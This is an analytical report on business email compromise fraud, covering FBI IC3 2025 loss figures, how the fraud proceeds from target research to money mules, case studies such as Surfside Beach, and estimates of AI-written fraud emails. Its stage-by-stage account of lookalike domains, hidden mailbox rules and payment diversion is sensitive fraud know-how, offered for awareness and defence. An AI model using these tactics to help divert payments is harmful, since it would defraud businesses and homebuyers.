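# Business email compromise and AI-written impersonation in the FBI's 2025 internet crime figures

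## What business email compromise is and who counts it

Business email compromise (BEC) is a fraud in which a criminal hijacks or imitates an identity that a business trusts in order to divert a payment to the wrong bank account. The criminal may pose as a chief executive, a supplier, a lawyer or an ordinary employee, usually by email. The person who makes the payment is usually authorized to make it and believes the request is genuine. For 2025, victims reported $3.05 billion in BEC losses to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the FBI collects reports of online crime. Only investment fraud had higher reported losses.

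### What the FBI counts as BEC

The current definition of business email compromise (BEC), in an appendix to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, covers more than email. The targets are businesses or individuals who work with suppliers or regularly pay by wire transfer. Criminals compromise their email accounts, phone numbers or virtual meeting applications, which results in an "unauthorized transfer of funds". They do this through computer intrusion or social engineering, which means manipulating people. A phone call in a cloned voice or a video meeting with a fake finance director can therefore count as BEC.

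A criminal can commit BEC without breaking into anything, because the word "compromise" is also used loosely. The FBI's *Business E-mail Compromise* (2015), an early public warning, describes an executive's account as compromised whether the criminal has hacked it or only spoofed it by making a message look as if it came from there.

Individuals can also be victims. In March 2025 IC3 received a BEC complaint about an elderly person in Missouri who was about to close on a property. The person had received an email, seemingly from the title company, the firm that handles the transfer of ownership, with instructions to wire over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. Many victims are homebuyers. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a US Treasury bureau that collects reports of suspicious transactions from banks, studied BEC in the real estate sector in 2020 and 2021 and found that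 individual homebuyers suffered disproportionately.

Five variants recur in the FBI's notices:

- Executive impersonation uses a message apparently from a chief executive or finance chief to tell the employee who handles payments to wire money, or sometimes to instruct the bank directly.
- In vendor impersonation the criminal poses as a regular supplier and asks the customer to pay an invoice into a new account.
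- Payroll diversion, which the FBI's *Business Email Compromise The $26 Billion Scam* covers in detail, starts with an email to the personnel or payroll department, apparently from an employee, that asks for the next salary to go to a different account (generally one behind a prepaid card).
- Property-closing fraud relies on access to the mailbox of someone involved in a house sale: the criminal follows the sale and then sends false payment instructions, as the FBI's *Business Email Compromise* explains in an update with figures up to 2022.
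- Lawyer impersonation joined the list with the FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2015), an August update to that year's first warning: someone claims to be handling a confidential or urgent matter, often near the end of the working day or week, and presses for a quick or secret transfer.

The sums vary widely. Payroll diversion cost an average of $7,904 per complaint in the eighteen months to June 2019, while the property cases of 2022 cost 2,284 victims $446.1 million, or roughly $195,000 each. Some cases the FBI has filed under BEC involved no payment. The FBI's *Business E-mail Compromise*, an update with figures up to May 2016, describes criminals who posed as executives and asked staff for employees' tax forms, starting just before the 2016 tax season. The 2025 definition describes a scam that ends in a transfer of funds, so it fits those cases badly.

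### Phishing, ransomware and unpaid invoices

Phishing is closely related to BEC. The FBI uses the term for unsolicited emails, text messages and calls that purport to come from a legitimate company and ask for personal details, financial details or passwords. Phishers are after information, while BEC criminals are after a payment. Phishing often leads to BEC. For example, an employee types a password into a false login page, and the criminal then uses the mailbox to redirect an invoice. A trade-press explainer, ITPro's *What is business email compromise (BEC)?*, treats BEC as a form of phishing. That is defensible as a description of technique, but it would confuse the statistics, because IC3 counts the two separately and their figures are very different. Phishing produces a very large number of complaints with small losses, while BEC produces far fewer complaints with large losses.

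Ransomware is malicious software that blocks access to a computer system until the owner pays. The criminal has to announce the attack to collect, whereas BEC works only while the victim notices nothing. A BEC payment request needs no malicious software, although the criminal may have used some earlier to get into a mailbox. IC3 recorded $32 million of ransomware losses for 2025, about 1 percent of the BEC figure. The true cost of ransomware is much higher, because the recorded figure normally leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs, and some victims give the FBI no loss figure at all.

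In an ordinary invoice dispute, two real parties disagree, perhaps about whether the goods arrived or were any good. IC3 classifies the fraudulent version as non-payment/non-delivery, in which a seller ships goods and never gets the money, or a buyer pays and never gets the goods. In vendor impersonation, the buyer and the supplier may agree about everything, but the buyer's payment has gone to a third person instead of the supplier. Adam Pilton, a former police cybercrime detective, told ITPro about a small manufacturer that received an invoice for about £4,000 that looked identical to hundreds of earlier ones from the same supplier except for the bank details. Such a case can look like a late payment until somebody compares the account numbers.

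### How BEC became a category

The FBI used to call business email compromise the "Man-in-the-E-mail Scam". It changed the name to stress the business angle and to avoid confusion with an unrelated scam. The FBI has complaint data on the fraud going back to 2009, and IC3 began tracking it on 1 October 2013. By 1 December 2014, the FBI had counted 2,126 victims in the United States and abroad, with losses of $215 million.

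The definition then covered only businesses that worked with foreign suppliers or regularly made wire transfers. A companion category, email account compromise, covered individuals who regularly made such transfers. IC3 merged the two in 2017 because the techniques had grown similar. The FBI's *2017 Internet Crime Report* gives 15,690 complaints and over $675 million in losses for the combined crime type, which already ranked first by loss that year. The FBI has since added phone numbers and virtual meetings to the definition. The wider definition may therefore explain part of BEC's growth over the decade, but it can hardly account for a rise from $675 million to $3.05 billion.

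### From complaint to statistic

IC3 opened in May 2000. Anyone who thinks they have been the victim of an online crime can file a complaint on its website, and people filed 1,008,597 complaints in 2025. The FBI may pass a complaint to federal, state, local or foreign police for possible investigation, but it does not promise to answer every one.

Analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and assign them a crime type and an adjusted loss, which is the loss figure after review. Each complaint gets only one crime type, but IC3 can then add descriptors, which are tags for the medium or tool behind the crime. The 2025 figures use three descriptors: cryptocurrency, crimes against children, and AI related. IC3 applies the AI-related descriptor when the information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence.

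Suppose a company's bookkeeper wires $90,000 to a false supplier after a phone call and mentions in the complaint that the caller's voice seemed to be an AI clone. If the analysts classify the case as BEC and accept the amount, they add one complaint and $90,000 to both the BEC total and the total for the AI-related descriptor. If nothing in the complaint refers to AI, the case counts toward the BEC total but not the AI total. Adding descriptor totals to crime-type totals would therefore count some losses twice. About $30 million of the 2025 BEC losses also carried the AI-related descriptor.

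Several smaller rules affect how far the numbers can bear weight:

- Some people file more than once. The FBI removes duplicate losses "as much as possible", which is less than completely.
- The complainant is whoever fills in the form. A 62-year-old bookkeeper who reports an employer's loss can therefore appear among complainants over 60, and the BEC total does not separate companies from private individuals.
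- Crime types and losses can change later, as investigators learn more. The annual figures are a snapshot.

The totals cover only reported losses. An unknown number of victims never report, as CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) points out. A company may keep quiet out of embarrassment or for other reasons. The $3.05 billion figure therefore probably understates the cost of BEC, and IC3's data alone cannot show by how much.

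The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) gives a much larger figure for BEC, $55.5 billion between October 2013 and December 2023. This is "exposed" loss, which the FBI defined in 2015 as actual plus attempted loss. The total also draws on police and bank filings from around the world, and complaints to IC3 account for about $21.7 billion of it. A yearly average of the $55.5 billion is therefore not comparable with the annual BEC figure.

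### The ranking for 2025

The FBI released its 2025 figures on 6 April 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Total losses were $20.877 billion. Investment fraud caused the largest losses, at $8.65 billion, followed by BEC at $3.05 billion and tech support fraud, in which the criminal poses as a technician or customer service agent, at $2.13 billion. The table also includes the three related crime types discussed above. Each average is the total loss divided by the number of complaints.

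| Crime type | Complaints, 2025 | Reported loss | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Tech/customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Non-payment/non-delivery | 56,478 | $503 million | $8,900 |
| Phishing/spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32 million | $9,000 |

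BEC ranked ninth by number of complaints, with about 2.5 percent of the total, but accounted for nearly 15 percent of losses. The average loss of $123,000 per complaint may not be typical, because a few very large transfers can raise it. In April 2025, a single BEC incident at a city government office in Oregon involved more than $6 million, about fifty times the average.

### Language models

The FBI lists BEC among the frauds that AI can assist, and mentions "chat generators" that can quickly produce official-sounding emails in the style of a company's chief executive. These tools use language models, which are AI systems that write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers train a model on a very large amount of text, from which it learns grammar, many facts and many habits of style. Further training makes it follow instructions, and most people use the resulting model through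 a chatbot such as ChatGPT. A user can steer it by describing the text they want or by supplying samples of someone's writing for it to imitate.

Press reports in May 2026 claimed that AI now copies the writing styles of executives, vendors and accountants, and that small businesses are the main targets. The first claim rests on AI's ability to imitate writing from samples. But criminals wrote convincing payment requests before this technology existed. In January 2015, nearly eight years before the release of ChatGPT, the FBI noted that fraudulent requests were "well-worded, specific to the business being victimized" and did not raise suspicion. That August, the FBI also asked victims to mention any poorly worded or ungrammatical emails in their complaints, so not every criminal wrote so well.

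## How the fraud works, from first contact to stolen payment

In a BEC fraud, the criminal first finds out who pays whom and acquires an identity that the payer trusts, then sends an email asking for money. Someone then has to move the money out of the receiving account before the victim notices. The pattern is "strikingly consistent" from case to case, according to Kroll's *The Industrialized Fraud Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which draws on the hundreds of BEC incidents the firm investigates each year. An indictment in South Carolina alleges the same sequence, according to *12 Indicted in Multi-Million Dollar Business Email Compromise Scheme*, a notice from the inspector general of USAID, the US foreign aid agency. The defendants allegedly identified their victims' contacts, bank accounts and business practices, posed as colleagues or suppliers, then mixed the proceeds among their own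 accounts and sent part of the money abroad.

The stages below follow an example with two invented companies. Dunmore Builders, a contractor with 20 employees, owes Kellet Lumber $48,000 for roof timbers, due on Friday. Dunmore's bookkeeper prepares the payments and the owner approves them.

### Choosing a target

The criminal needs to know that one organization pays another, and ideally who handles the payments. Public bodies publish much of this information. Contract awards, council minutes and permit filings name the contractors and often the payment schedule, as the email security company Paubox explains in *Town lost $545,000 after verifying payment change by email* (2026). In March 2026 the City of Wilmington, North Carolina, warned in *Pause Before You Pay* (2026) that criminals were sending false invoices to permit applicants. It said the emails often contained the correct address,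 parcel number or case number from public records. Some such emails also use the names of real city officials, according to an FBI warning reported by the Berkeley Observer.

The victim usually sees nothing at this stage. The criminal may guess wrong, for instance by writing to a company that no longer uses the supplier, but loses very little by it.

In the example, Kellet's website shows a school roof that Dunmore built with Kellet's timber, and Dunmore's website names the bookkeeper. A criminal could guess from this that Dunmore pays Kellet, but not that it owes $48,000 or that the money is due on Friday.

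### Obtaining a believable identity

The simplest method is to change the display name. Every email carries a sender's name as well as an address, and the sender can type any name. Many email programs show only the name by default, so a message from an unrelated free account can appear in the inbox as "Kellet Lumber Accounts". The trick fails if the recipient looks at the full address. Forging Kellet's exact address would fool even a recipient who looks at it, but email authentication, a set of automatic checks on where a message came from, can detect the forgery.

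An email from a lookalike domain gets past authentication because the criminal owns the domain. Replies also go to the criminal, which makes a long conversation possible. The Record's *Tennessee school district loses $3.4 million to a fake curriculum vendor* describes a finance director who exchanged several messages about bank details and payment dates with someone who seemed to represent Pearson, a supplier of online courses. The sender's address ended in ".quest" instead of ".com". Nacha (2026), the body that oversees a US network for electronic bank payments, reported that more than half of the respondents to an Association for Financial Professionals survey said their companies had received emails from domains only a letter or two away from real ones.

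In an account takeover, the criminal gets into a real mailbox, often with a password obtained by phishing. Many companies also require a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone. Kroll finds that criminals often get around this check by waiting until the user has logged in and then stealing or abusing that login.

A hijacked mailbox is much more effective for fraud than a spoofed address. The message comes from the right account, so checking the address reveals nothing and the message passes authentication. The mailbox also contains facts that an outsider would have to guess, such as the amounts and due dates of unpaid invoices, who approves them, and what the two sides last discussed. The criminal can reply inside an existing thread, with months of real messages below the reply.

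A criminal who controls a mailbox can also choose what its owner sees. Intruders set up rules that alert them when a message about a payment arrives, and they divert replies so the owner doesn't see them, as Sellers explains in *What a $545,000 email scam in a South Carolina beach town reveals* (2026). In a New York case, someone allegedly used the hacked email account of a charter school's finance director to send a payment request to the Hempstead school district. The district discovered the fraud only after the money had moved, according to *She Cashed Out $338K in Days* (2026).

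The owner of a taken-over email account may notice a login from an unfamiliar place, a sent message they did not write, or a mail rule they did not create. In ITPro, security researcher Joe Stewart advised companies to watch for rules that redirect certain emails to outside systems.

On Monday, Kellet's accounts clerk types a password into a fake login page. By evening, the criminal has found the $48,000 invoice and an email thread in which the clerk and Dunmore's bookkeeper discuss a late delivery.

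### Choosing the moment

Criminals often wait for a real invoice or a property closing, because a payment the victim already expects to make needs little explanation. In a closing, the buyer expects to wire a large sum by a fixed date and to receive instructions from people they may barely know. In June 2026, a federal jury in South Carolina considered a case against one fraud ring. Tega Cay Sun's *A $25 Million Email Lie* (2026), which covers the case, describes victims who were in the middle of a purchase when they received updated wire instructions that appeared to come from their own lawyer.

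Criminals do not always have to press for a quick payment. In November 2018 Cabarrus County in North Carolina received a request to change the bank account for the contractor building its new high school. Staff updated the record, and on 21 December the county sent its next scheduled payment, about $2.5 million, to the criminals' account. It later recovered about $770,000, according to Trend Micro's *US$1.7 Million Stolen From North Carolina County*. The wait was risky for the criminals because any conversation about payment between the county and the real contractor could have exposed the change.

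A well-timed request looks like routine business to the victim. The fraud can fail if the request arrives after the customer has paid the invoice, or on a morning when the customer is on the phone to the supplier.

Dunmore's bookkeeper writes to Kellet on Wednesday morning to confirm that the payment will go out on Friday. The criminal reads the message before the clerk does and hides it.

### The request

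By now the criminal needs only a plausible reason to change the payment details and an account to receive the money. The criminal might claim that the supplier has switched banks or prefers electronic transfers to paper checks. Supporting documents help, and in Cabarrus County they included a signed form for electronic payments and signed bank paperwork.

The email a victim receives may be almost entirely genuine. Stewart told ITPro that BEC criminals modify real business emails, which makes the fraud much harder to detect than mass phishing.

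The victim has the best chance to stop the fraud at this stage. The new account may be in an unexpected place or under an unrelated name, and an altered document may contain mismatched fonts. The victim can also make a call-back check by phoning the supplier on a number already on file. This works even when the supplier's mailbox has been hijacked, because the criminal controls the supplier's email but probably not its telephone. The check fails if the employee calls a number from the fraudulent message.

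On Wednesday afternoon the bookkeeper receives a reply in the thread about the late delivery. It contains another apology for the delay, a notice that Kellet has moved to a new bank, and a corrected invoice, still for $48,000. The bookkeeper replies to ask whether the change of bank is permanent, and the criminal answers within ten minutes that it is.

### The transfer

The victim's own staff make the payment using the company's normal banking login, so the bank sees an authorized customer paying a bill. Most BEC payments in the United States go by wire transfer or through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that also carries salaries and direct debits. A wire usually arrives the same day and is hard to reverse. ACH payments move in batches and may take a day or more, which sometimes leaves slightly more time to stop them.

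An FBI chart shows how BEC victims sent their money. One method, apparently the FBI's combined category for wire transfers and ACH payments, accounts for 86 percent of reports, and the others account for 7, 3, 2 and 2 percent. These are shares of reports, not of the money lost.

The FBI's chart identifies payment methods only by color, and people have read it in opposite ways. *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*, a summary by the law firm Adams and Reese, gives 86 percent for cryptocurrency and 7 percent for wire and ACH, and concludes that BEC has changed fundamentally. CyberScoop and Carr (2026), in *How a 'Quick Favor' Email Can Redirect a Client’s Refund*, take wire transfers to be the main method.

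The FBI's cryptocurrency figures make the law firm's reading very unlikely. *FBI IC3 2025 Report Breakdown* (Witchey, 2026) lists the three crime types with the largest cryptocurrency losses in 2025 as investment fraud at $7.2 billion, tech support fraud at $1.2 billion and personal data breaches at $939 million. BEC is not among them, so its cryptocurrency losses were at most $939 million, or 31 percent of the BEC total. If 86 percent of BEC losses had been in cryptocurrency, that would have been about $2.6 billion, and BEC would have ranked second.

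On Friday, Dunmore's owner checks that the amount matches the invoice and approves an ACH payment. The accounting system marks the bill as paid, and nothing looks wrong to anyone at the company.

### Moving the money on

The criminal needs bank accounts that investigators will not easily connect to the fraud. These often belong to money mules, people who knowingly or unknowingly receive stolen money and pass it on. For example, the false closing instructions sent to the elderly homebuyer in Missouri directed payment to an account whose owner was also a victim, of an overpayment scam, in which a stranger sends too much money and asks for some of it back. According to the FBI, the owner had instructions to send $1 million on to an account in Hong Kong.

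A scheme can still fail at this late stage. The same account had also received wires from other victims, and the FBI had banks freeze it in March 2025. When the Oregon city office wired more than $6 million to it the following month, the receiving bank already knew about the account and contacted the sending bank, which recalled the wire. Reusing an account carries this risk, but finding new accounts and willing mules takes effort.

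If nobody freezes the money, it can pass through several banks within days or leave the banking system as cryptocurrency or cash. The victim often learns of the loss only when the real supplier asks about an unpaid bill. The usual payment terms help the criminal, because a supplier that expects to wait 30 days for its money will not ask about it after two.

Dunmore's $48,000 goes into the account of a man who believes he processes payments for an online employer. He forwards most of it on Monday and keeps a small commission. Two weeks later, Kellet's clerk phones to ask when Dunmore will pay.

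### Surfside Beach, South Carolina

In March 2026 Surfside Beach, a town of about 4,300 people, was burying overhead power and fiber-optic lines along Ocean Boulevard and owed its contractor, Wildcat Contractors of Gastonia, North Carolina, a fourth payment of $545,598.30. On the morning of 9 March the town's public works director and Wildcat's chief executive exchanged messages about when the check would be ready. Ninety minutes later, someone posing as Wildcat's project manager asked for an electronic transfer instead. Scott Calvert, who covered the case for the *Wall Street Journal*, described the request in WFAE's *SC beach town loses $500,000 in phishing scam* (2026).

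The message came from a lookalike domain that replaced the lowercase l in "wildcat" with a capital I, which looks identical in many fonts. The criminal had also registered a false version of the town's domain, with an extra s after "surfside", and used it in messages to both sides, so the town and the contractor could each believe they were writing to the other.

The payment form listed a Los Angeles phone number and a Utah bank account, although the company was based in North Carolina. Wildcat's chief executive told Sellers that the signature appeared to come from an unrelated document. Town staff reviewed the request and found no warning signs, according to *$545,000 Wire Fraud Raises the Stakes for Contract Payments*, an account by the law firm Ward and Smith.

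The town tried to verify the change. On 13 March, the day of the payment, it emailed Wildcat's real domain to ask for a call and got a reply with a phone number. Paubox reports that it is still unclear whether an employee or the criminal sent that reply. The town never reached the chief executive by phone. It discovered the diversion on 27 April, 45 days after paying, according to Hoodline's *Surfside Beach Stung As Insurer Nixes Payout On $545K Cyber Heist* (2026).

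Nobody has publicly established how the criminal knew about the payment. The criminal could have learned about the project and the contractor from public records, but the request arrived 90 minutes after a private exchange about the check. That timing suggests that someone could read the thread, although it could be a coincidence. A forensic analysis found no improper access to the town's email accounts. According to WWAY's *Surfside Beach says investigators traced $545K payment scam to contractor’s side*, the mayor said insurance investigators placed the breach on the contractor's side, but the contractor's president denied that its email was compromised. The criminal may therefore have used both a lookalike domain and a hijacked mailbox.

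Almost anyone, or a language model, could have written the request to change the payment method for a bill that the town already meant to pay. The barely visible change of letter and the timing are enough to explain why the request worked.

### Clark County School District

The Clark County School District, which serves the Las Vegas area, lost about $1.4 million in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT. Its accounting staff sent a payment meant for Boyd Martin Construction to a bank account that a scammer allegedly controlled. The criminals had replaced the payment instructions by using domains that closely resembled those of both the district and the contractor, according to Hoodline's *Scammers Snake $1.4 Million From Vegas Schools In Crypto Caper* (2026). Nearly four years later, criminals also used lookalike domains for both parties against Surfside Beach.

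Investigators followed this money through several US bank accounts and then into cryptocurrency, which the criminals split among multiple addresses. One account, opened under a name that included "Construction", received about $190,000. A defendant who received about $95,000 passed cash through a bitcoin ATM in Indiana. Logins to some of the cryptocurrency accounts came largely from Ghana and Nigeria, Hoodline reports.

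Four women have faced charges over the fraud, and one appeared in court as recently as April 2026, according to Eftsure's *Cyber Brief for CFOs* (2026). Several defendants have pleaded guilty. The charges described in these reports mostly concern receiving and moving the money, so they reveal little about who wrote the emails.

### Where the writing matters

The quality of the writing matters most when the criminal asks for payment. A badly worded message can make a bookkeeper suspicious, and a criminal who has to answer questions over several days has more chances to make a mistake. Good writing matters even more when there is no real invoice, as when someone posing as the chief executive demands a secret transfer, because the criminal then has to justify the payment in the message itself.

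A criminal who has hijacked a mailbox has less need to write well. They can copy the greeting and sign-off from earlier emails, and the genuine messages earlier in the thread are much of what makes the request convincing. But they may first need a convincing phishing email to get the mailbox password, and recruiting an unwitting money mule also takes persuasion.

The other steps depend on information and access, so better writing doesn't help criminals learn when an invoice is due, make a lookalike domain harder to spot, or keep a receiving account open. AI could still help with some of this work in ways other than writing messages to the victim. Adam Pilton, the former detective, predicted in ITPro that criminals would use it to research businesses and create false invoices more easily.

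## What the FBI figures for 2025 say about AI's share

BEC losses rose in 2025, but more slowly than losses from internet crime as a whole. The table gives the FBI's figures for three years, with the last two columns calculated from its totals.

| Year | BEC complaints | Reported BEC loss | Average per complaint | BEC share of all reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.947 billion | $137,100 | 24% |
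| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.770 billion | $129,200 | 17% |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.047 billion | $123,000 | 15% |

BEC losses rose 10 percent in 2025, while losses from all internet crime rose 26 percent. BEC complaints rose 16 percent, close to the 17 percent rise in all complaints (from 859,532 to 1,008,597, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*). BEC losses grew more slowly than total losses because the average BEC loss fell for the second year in a row. From 2023 to 2025, BEC losses rose only 3 percent, less than general inflation, while investment fraud losses rose 89 percent.

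About two-thirds of the 2025 increase in BEC losses came from complainants aged 60 and over, whose reported losses rose from $385 million to $568 million. Some of them were reporting on behalf of an employer, and complainants do not have to give their age, so that share may partly reflect who filled in the form and whether they gave their age.

Some trade pages get the 2025 figures wrong. ScamWatchHQ pairs the 2025 loss with the 2024 count of 21,442 complaints and gets an average loss of about $140,000. This makes the average BEC loss appear to have risen in 2025, when it actually fell.

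### The complaints that mention AI

For 2025, IC3 applied the AI-related descriptor to 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, or 2.2 percent of all complaints and 4.3 percent of all losses. BEC accounted for 135 of those complaints and $30,256,592 of those losses. IC3 has no AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to measure yet.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | Share of that type's complaints | AI-related loss | Share of that type's losses |
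|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech/customer support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence/romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Phishing/spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million | 4.8% |

BEC ranks fourteenth by number of AI-related complaints but second by AI-related loss, because BEC cases are expensive with or without AI.

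The average AI-related BEC loss was about $224,000, nearly twice the average for all BEC, but this does not show that AI doubles losses. With only 135 cases, one or two very large transfers can raise the average substantially. If the total included a single $10 million case, the other 134 would average about $151,000. The cases in which somebody mentions AI are also unlikely to be a random sample. A company that has lost $2 million is more likely to pay for an investigation than one that has lost $8,000, and investigators may notice or suspect AI where a bookkeeper would not. Large cases would then be labeled AI-related more often even if criminals used AI equally often in small ones.

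### What the descriptor measures

The descriptor requires only that a complaint refer to AI, so nobody has to examine the email or recording or find out what software the criminal used. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million in investment losses as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, but a reference in a complaint can't establish that AI was used.

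The cryptocurrency descriptor has an almost identical definition. It requires only "some reference to virtual currency", but a victim who paid in bitcoin generally knows it. IC3 applied that descriptor to 1,526 BEC complaints with losses of $83.8 million, or 2.7 percent of BEC losses. A victim of an AI-written email has no comparable knowledge, because the email arrives as ordinary text. Good grammar doesn't show that AI wrote it, since plenty of criminals could write a good payment request before 2022.

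A cloned voice or fake video call may sound slightly wrong, and once the real executive denies having made the call, the victim has an obvious reason to suspect AI. The descriptor therefore probably captures voice and video more readily than writing. The FBI mentions both chat generators and voice cloning under BEC but does not divide the $30 million between them. Some or even most of the 135 complaints may be about voices, so the FBI's figure cannot be used to test the press claim that AI now copies the writing styles of executives, vendors and accountants.

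A complaint can also refer to AI as something other than the criminal's tool. Under the definition, a complaint about a fictitious AI company or a nonexistent "AI trading system" would qualify even if a person wrote the whole sales pitch. This may partly explain why investment fraud has a much higher AI share than BEC, since criminals can pretend to sell AI to investors but have no reason to mention it in a false invoice for roof timbers. The FBI does not publish a breakdown showing how many investment complaints are of this kind.

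### Whether $30 million is a minimum

Press coverage has mostly treated the AI figures as a lower limit. In the headline of *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*, SecureWorld adds that the real toll is "likely far higher". The FBI makes a similar argument about investment fraud, where AI-related losses were $632 million and all losses exceeded $8 billion. It says this demonstrates that many victims do not realize how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the two totals do not demonstrate it, because they would look the same if criminals had not used AI in most of the cases.

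A better argument for an undercount is that victims cannot see how an email was written. If a criminal had used a chatbot to write to Dunmore's bookkeeper in the earlier example, the complaint would describe a changed bank account and a hijacked thread. It would not mention AI, because nobody at Dunmore or Kellet would have reason to bring it up.

The count could also be too high, because some victims who have read about AI fraud in the news will blame AI for an email that a person wrote. A company may also find it less embarrassing to say it was fooled by AI than by a misspelled domain. The AI-related count is so small that even a low rate of such errors could account for most of it. If 1 in 200 BEC complainants wrongly mentioned AI, that would produce about 124 complaints, compared with the 135 recorded. There is no evidence that the rate is this high, but no published check has ruled it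 out.

Criminals very probably used AI in more than 135 of the 24,768 BEC cases. But 135 is not a certain minimum, because some of those complaints may be wrong about AI. The $30 million is even less reliable as a minimum for losses *caused* by AI, because in some of those cases the criminal may have used a chatbot to tidy up a message that would have worked anyway.

SecureWorld also makes a stronger claim than the FBI about AI-written emails, describing executive impersonations with the tone, vocabulary and contextual detail of a specific organization's leadership. The FBI mentions only official-sounding emails and does not measure how close the imitation is.

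### Complaints missing from the AI tables

The FBI reports 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893.3 million in losses for 2025, but its breakdown by 26 crime types covers only 13,496 complaints and $798.6 million. The remaining 8,868 complaints (40 percent) and $94.8 million in losses (11 percent) have no listed crime type.

The FBI does not explain the gap. Its main table for 2025 has a similar gap, with crime types adding up to 768,452 of the 1,008,597 complaints. In both tables, the missing complaints involve relatively little money. Perhaps analysts never classified many of the smaller complaints, since they review complaints only "as appropriate". But the FBI also says that a descriptor becomes available only after someone has selected a crime type, in which case every AI-related complaint should have a crime type.

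A second, smaller mismatch is in the figures for complaints that involve both AI and cryptocurrency. One table gives 7,623 complaints with losses of $659 million, and another gives 8,712 with losses of $742 million. The tables may come from different dates or different searches of the database, but the FBI doesn't say.

Even if the entire unassigned $94.8 million belonged to BEC, which is very implausible, AI-related BEC losses would be about $125 million, or roughly 4 percent of all BEC losses. The missing crime types therefore cannot account for a large AI share. If there is one, it is in the complaints that never mentioned AI.

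### Estimates from the emails themselves

Another approach is to examine the fraudulent emails instead of the victims. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) did this in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* ("LLM" stands for large language model). The team, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda, studied hundreds of thousands of emails from February 2022 to April 2025 that Barracuda had caught.

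Nobody knows for certain who or what wrote a given email, so the researchers tested their detectors on malicious emails sent before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. They assumed that people had written practically all of these, so any "AI-written" label was almost certainly a mistake. This gave them a false-alarm rate, the share of human-written emails that a detector wrongly labels as AI. To check for the opposite error, they ran the detectors on AI-written emails they had generated themselves. All three detection methods they used indicated a steady rise in AI-written mail after ChatGPT's release.

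They estimated with the most precise of the three that AI wrote at least 14 percent of BEC emails by April 2025. The figure for spam was 51 percent. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) suggests that the share is lower for BEC because it involves precision and typically targets a senior person with a request for a transfer. Asaf Cidon, a Columbia professor who worked on the study, makes a similar point in Digital Terminal's *Over Half of Spam Emails Are Now AI-Generated, Barracuda Research Reveals* and adds that people still wrote the vast majority of BEC emails.

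Barracuda's summary does not give the detector's false-alarm rate as a number, and that rate makes some difference for a figure as low as 14 percent. If the detector labels 14 percent of emails as AI-written and catches every AI-written email, the true share would be about 13 percent with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and about 9.5 percent with a rate of 5 percent. Missed emails have the opposite effect. If the detector catches only 80 percent of AI-written emails and the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, the true share would be about 16.5 percent. The researchers call their estimate conservative, so they evidently think misses outweigh false alarms.

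The date trick measures how the detector treats human writing from 2022, but the people who write fraudulent emails may write differently in 2025. They may have picked up phrases from chatbots or copied an AI-written template by hand. Conversely, newer language models may produce text that the detector is worse at catching. The 14 percent figure is therefore less exact than it looks, though I don't expect either problem to change it to 1 percent or 80 percent.

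The estimate also uses data from a single source and covers English-speaking countries, according to CybersecAsia's *Fraudsters and cybercriminals tap AI for more sophisticated spam and BEC attacks* (2025). The sample includes only emails that Barracuda detected, so it contains too few AI-written emails if those slip past filters more often. The data end in April 2025, so there is no estimate for the remaining two-thirds of the year covered by the FBI's figures. If the rise continued, the average for the whole of 2025 was above 14 percent.

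The email study covers only text. In *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, Shein (2025) reports Cidon's view that AI-written spam is not a cause for worry as long as it remains text-based. The FBI's descriptor probably favors voice and video, so it and the email study may cover largely different cases.

The AI-written emails were more formal than the human-written ones and had fewer grammatical mistakes, but they did not convey significantly more or less urgency. Barracuda concludes that criminals mainly use AI to refine their emails, and possibly their English, while keeping the same tactics. Criminals also seem to generate several versions of one message to see which gets through. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, quotes the lead author, Wei Hao, making the same point.

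Real attacks also seem to make little use of personal detail. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares real spear-phishing emails, which are aimed at particular recipients, with emails that AI wrote from their targets' public social media posts. Automated judges rated 8.6 percent of the real emails as personalized, against 75 to 92 percent of the AI-written ones, depending on the model. Some of the real emails from 2023 onward may have been AI-assisted. If so, the criminals who used AI mostly did not use it to personalize their emails.

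Other researchers say they cannot quantify AI's influence on scams. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam text messages posted on Reddit, found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that try to start a conversation. The timing fits the arrival of ChatGPT, but the researchers could not tell human from AI text in their data. Text messages are short, so they give a detector less to analyze. Some BEC emails are just as short, particularly the opening ones that ask whether an employee is at their desk.

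### The 40 percent and 82.6 percent figures

Security companies have published much higher estimates. The best known for BEC is 40 percent, from VIPRE, which sells email security. Alger (2024) reports it in *AI is responsible for 40% of business email compromise (BEC) emails*, citing VIPRE's review of the second quarter of 2024. That is nearly three times the 14 percent that Columbia and Barracuda estimated for almost a year later, and their estimate for that quarter would have been lower.

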